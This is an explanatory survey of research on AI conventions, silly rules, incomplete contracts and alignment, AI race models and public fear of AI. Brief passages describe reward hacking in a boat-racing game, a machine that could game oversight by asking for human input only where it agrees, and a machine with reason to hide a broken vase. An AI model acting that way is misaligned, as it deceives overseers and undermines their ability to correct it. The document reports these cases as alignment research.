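Examples like those Lerer and Peysakhovich used can be hard to collect, because each must pair an action with the situation that prompted it. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) gave the example of a French driver in England, who can't know everything the English drivers are reacting to but can easily see that they keep left. Tucker, Zhou and Shah therefore added a larger set of actions recorded without their situations. A second network, the adversary, learns to distinguish these actions from the agent's own, and the agent gets an extra reward when the adversary mistakes its actions for recorded ones.

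This narrows the options but doesn't determine which is right. With four situations and two possible actions, an agent could behave in 2⁴ = 16 ways. If the records show that people take each action in half of the situations, only six of these remain, and a few complete examples can be enough to choose between them. Tucker and his colleagues tried the method on a navigation task, an image-encoding task and a lever-pulling game. In each, for at least one number of complete examples, it did as well as other methods given twice as many. They also warned that someone could use the trained adversary to single out people who don't behave like the majority.

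Lerer and Peysakhovich next worked on the case where the agent has no observations at all. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, start with two strangers who must each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, they get 1 point, except for one lever that gives only 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, but two agents trained separately will agree only about one time in nine. The sensible choice is the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Other-Play finds it by training each agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable parts of the game have been shuffled, so that arbitrary choices no longer earn a high score.

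The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints about colour or number. The highest possible score is 25. One kind of self-play agent scored 23.97 when playing with itself but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score between agents from different runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict whether a card was playable.

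Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, but the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so playing well with near-copies is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

Other-Play also assumes that the partner reasons in the same way. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, objected that people often settle on a convention because of their shared history, even when some option stands out. In much of the recent work, the agent instead adapts to its partner during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that identifies its teammate's type and adjusts, and reports that it worked well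 with a variety of people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, blocked some game states during training so that the agent would meet many kinds of imperfect partner. They also reported good results with people.

Sriraman and colleagues trained an agent to find out whether its partner could switch to a better convention. Some of its training partners knew one convention, and others could adapt to several but not all. When some conventions earned higher rewards than others, the agent did 10–50% better than earlier methods with adaptable partners. It did up to 5% worse with inflexible ones, because it used a few extra moves trying to get them to switch. All these partners were artificial, and people may be less patient with an agent that keeps trying to change how they do things.

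Agents still miss some human conventions entirely. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much players rely on conventions in Hanabi. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail if the player took every hint literally. If this predicts that 40% of plays will fail but only 14% do, the gap of 26 percentage points probably reflects information that players get from conventions. The gap was 26.16 points for human players and 21.68 for the agent that relied most on conventions, which had learned to interpret hints without human examples.

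Most of the difference between the human players and that agent came from one trick, in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. This kind of hint came just before about 4% of human plays and less than 0.5% of the agent's. The agent still scored higher than the average human game, 24.16 against 18.52, but rarely using the trick could make it a confusing partner. The human players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so this may be a fairly good case for learning from examples, the approach Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed.

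Language models can also form conventions among themselves. Researchers study this with a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the classical simulation of the game. In one run, all 24 agents shared a convention until six of them committed to a different one, and the whole group had switched 162 interactions later. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But if they are common, a newcomer that learns from last week's examples may pick up a convention that the group has already dropped.

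### Why a group might keep pointless rules

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if following it has no discernible direct effect on anyone else's welfare. A rule about what colour to wear to a funeral would fit this definition, while a rule about which side of the road to drive on would not. The researchers stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who keep them. Two of the three also presented a paper on incomplete contracts in Honolulu.

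One example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine hunting trips, but the men used only nine of the arrows because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that watched them to learn arrow-making might sensibly leave out the smoked feathers, but this would break a rule. The other men mocked the one man who used bright feathers and made much longer arrows, and he did not socialise with the village.

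Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained such rules with a model of a group that has no police and relies on bystanders to punish offenders.

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group or leave for good with a payoff of 0.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs. One is the potential victim and the other the bystander, and an outsider has a chance to break a rule.
3. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and others never do. Punishers pay a small cost, c, in every interaction to signal what they are.
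4. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Apart from the signalling cost, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they start with a belief about it and update that belief by counting the punishers and non-punishers they meet.

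A silly rule, such as a dress code, lets members of a group see at no risk whether bystanders enforce rules. If a bystander ignores a breach of the dress code, nobody is hurt, but everyone present learns that this person probably wouldn't step in against a thief either. In the model, silly interactions are added to the important ones, so if 90% of interactions are silly, a member sees ten bystanders for every one whose behaviour matters.

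When signalling is free, more silly rules are always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that as the share of interactions governed by silly rules approaches 100%, members lose nothing by starting out without knowing the share of punishers. For example, if 99.99% of interactions are silly, a new member can watch 100 interactions, estimate the share of punishers well and decide whether to stay, with only about a 1% chance of having met an important interaction.

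Signalling usually has a cost, so the researchers also simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. The starting beliefs in the table amount to having already seen a certain number of punishers and non-punishers.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting belief | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 30 to 20, a firm 60% | Groups shrink and collapse more often as the cost rises |
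| False alarm | 60% | 1.2 to 0.8, a shaky 60% | Groups survive more often if signalling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | 1.2 to 0.8, a shaky 60% | Groups break up sooner if signalling is cheap |

Members with a shaky belief overreact to meeting one non-punisher, lowering their estimate from 60% to 40%, while members with a firm belief lower theirs only to 59%. In the false alarm, groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before the rest had seen enough for their estimates to settle. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about three-quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. In the real decline, a quick collapse is the good outcome, because members who stay lose more than they gain.

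In a stable group, silly rules are a waste, since everyone already knows what they would learn from them. If 95% of interactions involve silly rules and a punisher loses 0.02 with each signal, the punisher loses 0.4 for every important interaction, in which even the victim can expect to gain only 0.2. In the model, silly rules are therefore useful when they are easy to enforce and people have reason to doubt one another, for example after many newcomers have arrived.

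The weakest assumption is that the same people enforce both silly and serious rules. A neighbour who complains about an unmown lawn may well ignore a burglary. If enforcing silly rules is a poor predictor of enforcing serious ones, most of the benefit disappears. The model also leaves out the effort of obeying silly rules, which is considerable for the Awá.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew two lessons for AI. A system that can't tell silly rules from important ones will expect speeding rules to differ between countries as much as dress codes do. It will also treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important, so when it can't obey them all, it will compromise on each of them equally. The researchers also asked, but did not try to answer, whether large numbers of machines such as self-driving cars ignoring silly rules would make it harder for people to see whether the important ones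 still hold.

### Tests with learning agents and language models

The members of the simulated groups already knew how to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents had to learn this from scratch in a foraging game. Eight players at a time collected berries of 24 types, worth 4 points each. One type was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later and reduced the value of every berry to 1 point. Players could fire a beam at each other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

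The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry put a mark on the player that the others could see, and anyone who hit a marked player got 35 points, a net gain of 15. In the third, eating one particular harmless berry also marked the player.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal. A taboo on the poisonous berry helped, and agents that also had the pointless taboo spent even less time poisoned throughout training. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent players, but no group with both taboos did.

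The benefit to the group's total reward was much narrower. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significant only in the third and fourth tenths of training. Later, the reward lost by enforcing a useless rule probably cancelled it out. The silly rule also helped for a different reason than in the original model. It gave agents more practice at catching offenders, whereas in the model it helped members learn about each other. The experiment therefore supports the idea that silly rules can be useful more than it supports the original explanation. Köster and colleagues also supplied the taboos and the reward for punishing, so they did not show how a group would develop either.

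In October 2026, *Reading the Room*, by Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested whether language models can learn arbitrary rules from a group. Of the 48 norms tested, 38 were simple instructions, such as including a star or writing exactly three paragraphs. The other ten used made-up words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, discussed hard exam questions with two other models that had been given the norm. The newcomer had not, but it had access to the messages they sent each other. If its own message followed the norm, the other models shared their reasoning. If not, they replied only "No response."

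A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. They then added a second model to rewrite the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. The best of these models, Gemma 4 31B, followed the norms 69% of the time on average, and two others managed about 35%. Across the models, norms that required a single insertion were the easiest and were followed 61% of the time, while those that required an exact count were followed 17% of the time. One model began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the rule required that instead. The two rules differ only in the word, so the model can hardly have been learning the rule itself.

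Wynn and colleagues then gave the insiders personal habits that nobody enforced. The better a system followed the real norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the system inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside. The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave the insiders habits that used up many of them, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that understood what the group enforced would have skipped the sonnet. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Young children do better in comparable experiments, copying fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

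Most of the models in the study were small, so stronger ones may do better. All 48 norms were arbitrary, so the study did not test whether a model can tell a silly rule from an important one. The newcomers had trouble even telling a rule from a habit. The Awá example suggests that other people's reactions can reveal the difference, since the other men's mockery showed the ethnographers that dark feathers were a rule.

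## Misstated goals, the AI race and public fear of AI

No employment contract lists everything a worker must not do, so employers rely on workers to pick up unstated rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers of AI systems have the same problem as employers, and that economists and lawyers already knew a good deal about it.

### Why contracts and reward functions have gaps

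Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, who has her own interests. In theory, the principal could write a complete contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. The agent would then do best for herself by doing what the principal wanted.

Real contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. Often a contract omits a circumstance because nobody thought of it, or because it seemed too unlikely to be worth a lawyer's time. Sometimes the reason is that a court couldn't check whether it had occurred. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate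 or let a judge decide.

Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought designers should expect such errors and plan for them, as people who draft contracts do.

Their main example, borrowed from an earlier paper on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trains in an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases.

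She does so because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones, whereas the robot has only its reward function. Her employer could charge her for the vase or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Both sides know when they sign that law and custom will fill the gaps, so they can risk signing an incomplete contract.

An obvious fix is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but no fixed penalty is right in every case. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make their recovery less likely.

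Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on machines that can predict how a community would judge an action, whatever its norms, and that count expected disapproval against the action. They distinguished this task from learning a person's preferences, because norms belong to a group. Experiments by Wynn and colleagues suggest that the task is still difficult, at least for small models.

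### What economics offers and where the analogy is weak

The most useful result they took from economics concerns agents with several tasks. If a school pays teachers based on test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a self-driving car rewarded strongly for speed may neglect to make room for other drivers, which is hard to score. Weakening the reward for speed could make the car a better driver, even though speed is easy to measure.

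Another result is that when a contract can't cover an agent's most important decisions, it may be best to sell her the firm, so that she bears all the consequences. For a system that tags photos on a social network, this could mean rewarding it for advertising revenue and good publicity as well as accurate tags. This advice is riskier, because what people want from a social network is much harder to measure than the profit a firm's buyer usually wants. A system rewarded for advertising revenue might also find worse ways to raise it than careful tagging.

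Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered more capable systems that might resist correction. Employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability if less able people find it harder to get one. Similarly, a machine's willingness to ask for human input might be evidence that its goals are good, because a badly aligned machine loses more by being overruled. They noted that a machine could exploit this by asking often about matters on which it agreed with people and not asking about the rest.

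The analogy is weakest on motives, because designers choose a machine's motives but not a worker's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replied that a conflict of interest still exists once a machine is pursuing a reward that differs from what people want. This is a good defence of the results about incentives, but it doesn't explain how implied terms could bind a machine. Fines and gossip deter a worker because she needs money and cares what people think of her, but they won't deter a machine unless someone builds those concerns into it.

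They suggested doing that, with human guilt as the model. A machine that minds being criticised has a reason to hide the broken vase, so it would have to mind doing anything that people would criticise if they knew about it.

### Contracts in later alignment research

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, compared AI systems with companies. A company that maximises profit tends to operate at the edge of what the law allows, so a small flaw in the law can cause real harm. They expected the same of AI systems that follow precise rules, and argued that broad principles, interpreted by people, would work better for companies.

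By 2026 the comparison with principals and agents was familiar enough for Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, to present it as a common way to frame alignment. Their own concern was that values change. In their simulation, each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values and pulls the person back towards it. If this pull is strong and never adapts, people can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances, like parties to a long contract they can't renegotiate. The simulation makes the strong assumption that each set of circumstances has a best set of values.

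Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, used the idea of a contract differently. They had in mind an agreement that everyone affected by a decision would accept, rather than a deal between an employer and a worker. Real negotiations are slow and expensive, so they proposed that an AI system choose among cheaper substitutes, such as following a rule or simulating the negotiation. In one version of the proposal, it picks the method with the highest expected value of

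Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C

where each Δu is one person's gain compared with having no agreement, and C is the cost of the method. Suppose a rule would give two people gains of 3 each at a cost of 1, for a score of 9 − 1 = 8. A simulated negotiation would find gains of 4 and 3 but cost 5, for a score of 12 − 5 = 7, so the system should follow the rule. With the vase, a robot might follow a rule against breaking things on most days, and work out what the owner and the patients would agree to when the boxes contain medical equipment.

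The formula's result depends on the units used to measure each person's gains, and there is no natural unit. If one person's gains are counted in units half as large, both products double while the costs stay the same. The scores become 17 and 19, so the system should now simulate the negotiation. Someone would have to choose the units, as well as decide whose gains to include.

### People who are inconsistent or still learning

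Human behaviour, which Dragan wanted robots to learn from, can mislead the robots when people act against their own goals or don't yet know what would serve them.

Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, modelled a dieter with an impulsive system that likes donuts and a deliberate one that prefers a kale smoothie. The deliberate system can overrule the impulsive one, but this takes more effort when the temptation is greater. On a simulated grid, the dieter takes a detour around the donut to reach the kale but eats the donut when it starts close by. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes one consistent goal, inferred that the dieter liked donuts, so an assistant that relied on it might fetch some. Peysakhovich's adapted method correctly attributed the preference to the impulsive system alone, provided it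 made the right assumption about whether that system foresees being overruled. The method was tested only on simulated dieters. It also treats the deliberate system's goals as the person's true goals, though some people's true goal may be to eat the donut.

*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studied people who were still learning. In each game, 52 people chose 30 times among six slot machines with unknown average payouts. In a bandit problem like this, players have to balance trying out machines against playing the best one found so far. In most games, an algorithm suggested a machine after the player had made a first choice. The researchers measured regret, the shortfall compared with always playing the best machine. People alone averaged 23 and the best algorithm 22, but people advised by that algorithm did better than either. They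 switched to the suggested machine only about once per game, so the advice seems to have worked mainly by changing what they tried later. An algorithm's own score poorly predicted how well the people it advised would do. The second-best algorithm was only 1 point worse on its own, but the people it advised did 6 points worse.

Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that AI researchers learn from parents, especially those who expect their children to turn out very different from themselves. Such parents know that children pick up prejudice from an unjust world, and developers should likewise assume that training data contains prejudice, they argued. They also noted that a child who learns a lesson remains the same person, whereas retraining a model may discard what the old one had learned. This difference would matter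 morally if models ever became conscious. The comparison is more useful for raising such questions than for guiding engineers.

### Modelling an AI race

At the first conference, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both an actual race to develop AI and talk of one. Their paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, shared that year's main prize, according to AIES's *Best Paper Award* (2018). A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. Talk of a race can be harmful even if nobody is racing yet, because a government that thinks its rival has started has a reason to start too. Calo also criticised talk of a race a year later.

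Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, proposed studying an AI race with evolutionary game theory, which models populations whose members tend to copy whoever is doing best. In their first model, two teams each need W steps to build a powerful AI. In every round, a team can develop safely, which costs c and takes it one step forward, or unsafely, which costs nothing and takes it s steps forward. The teams divide a market income of b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of B. A team that always ignores safety loses everything with probability p.

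Suppose that c = 1, b = 10, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, that nobody catches unsafe teams, and that p is 50%. Two safe teams each earn 5 − 1 = 4 per round from the market and 50 from half the prize spread over 100 rounds, for a total of 54. An unsafe team with a safe rival earns 6 per round from the market and wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which adds 150 per round. The risk of disaster halves this total from 156 to 78. The table shows a team's expected payoff per round in each case.

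| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 54 | 3 |
| Team is unsafe | 78 | 40 |

A team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe teams earn less than two safe ones, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. When that game is repeated, players can often sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. This fails here because a team that starts out safe and then copies an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and never wins the prize. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts therefore planned to study rewards and penalties, such as shutting unsafe teams out of shared research.

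In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) then worked out when regulation would help. In a short race, the prize matters far more than market income. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so each can expect s(1 − p) times as much per round. Safety is better for both if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But when half of its rivals are safe and half unsafe, an unsafe team can expect 3s(1 − p) times as much as a safe one, because it beats every safe rival outright. Safe development spreads by imitation only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

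| Risk of disaster | Better for the teams | What teams end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | None |

With more than two teams, the middle range grows until the top range disappears, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the race. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the distant prize, safe teams usually do well without regulation, and in the model it is sometimes better to encourage more risk.

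These recommendations depend heavily on what counts as a disaster. In the model, a disaster means that a developer loses its winnings, and a 30% chance of that may be worth taking. The researchers also let the damage spread to other teams, which made no difference in short races, but they did not count harm to the public. Counting it would reduce the lower threshold, so regulation would help at much smaller risks. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, points out that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes all, although companies can also share safety tests or profits.

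Researchers have since had people and language models play a similar game. In the version in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development is again 1.5 times as fast, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe choice raises a company's risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's choices depended on the rival's previous move and the state of the race. In a simplified model of that experiment, matching a safe rival's behaviour was the only stable strategy when the maximum risk was 90%, but not at the two lower levels tested. Frontier language models followed more extreme strategies than people did, which is a reason not to use them in place of people in such studies.

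In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenged the idea that winning a race to superintelligence would be worth it. The usual case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, a rival about to lose would have a strong reason to use force first. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race would also raise the risk that people lose control of the technology and that liberal democracy suffers.

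### What the public feared

Cave returned in 2019 with Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal to present *"Scary Robots"*, a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 people in the UK. They asked about four hopes and four fears. The hopes were that AI would make life easier, extend it, satisfy people's desires and give them power over their enemies. The fears were that people would become obsolete, lose their humanity, grow apart from each other or face an uprising of machines.

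Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, excited respondents more than they worried them, so two of the supposed hopes were mainly sources of concern. When the researchers asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. Respondents also tended to feel that they could not influence how AI developed, either because companies or governments had the power or because technology would advance regardless.

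The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked more simply whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned. Half of American adults were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited. The British and American results are not directly comparable, since the questions differed as well as the countries. But concern rose in Pew's surveys as chatbots came into wide use, so greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have reassured people.
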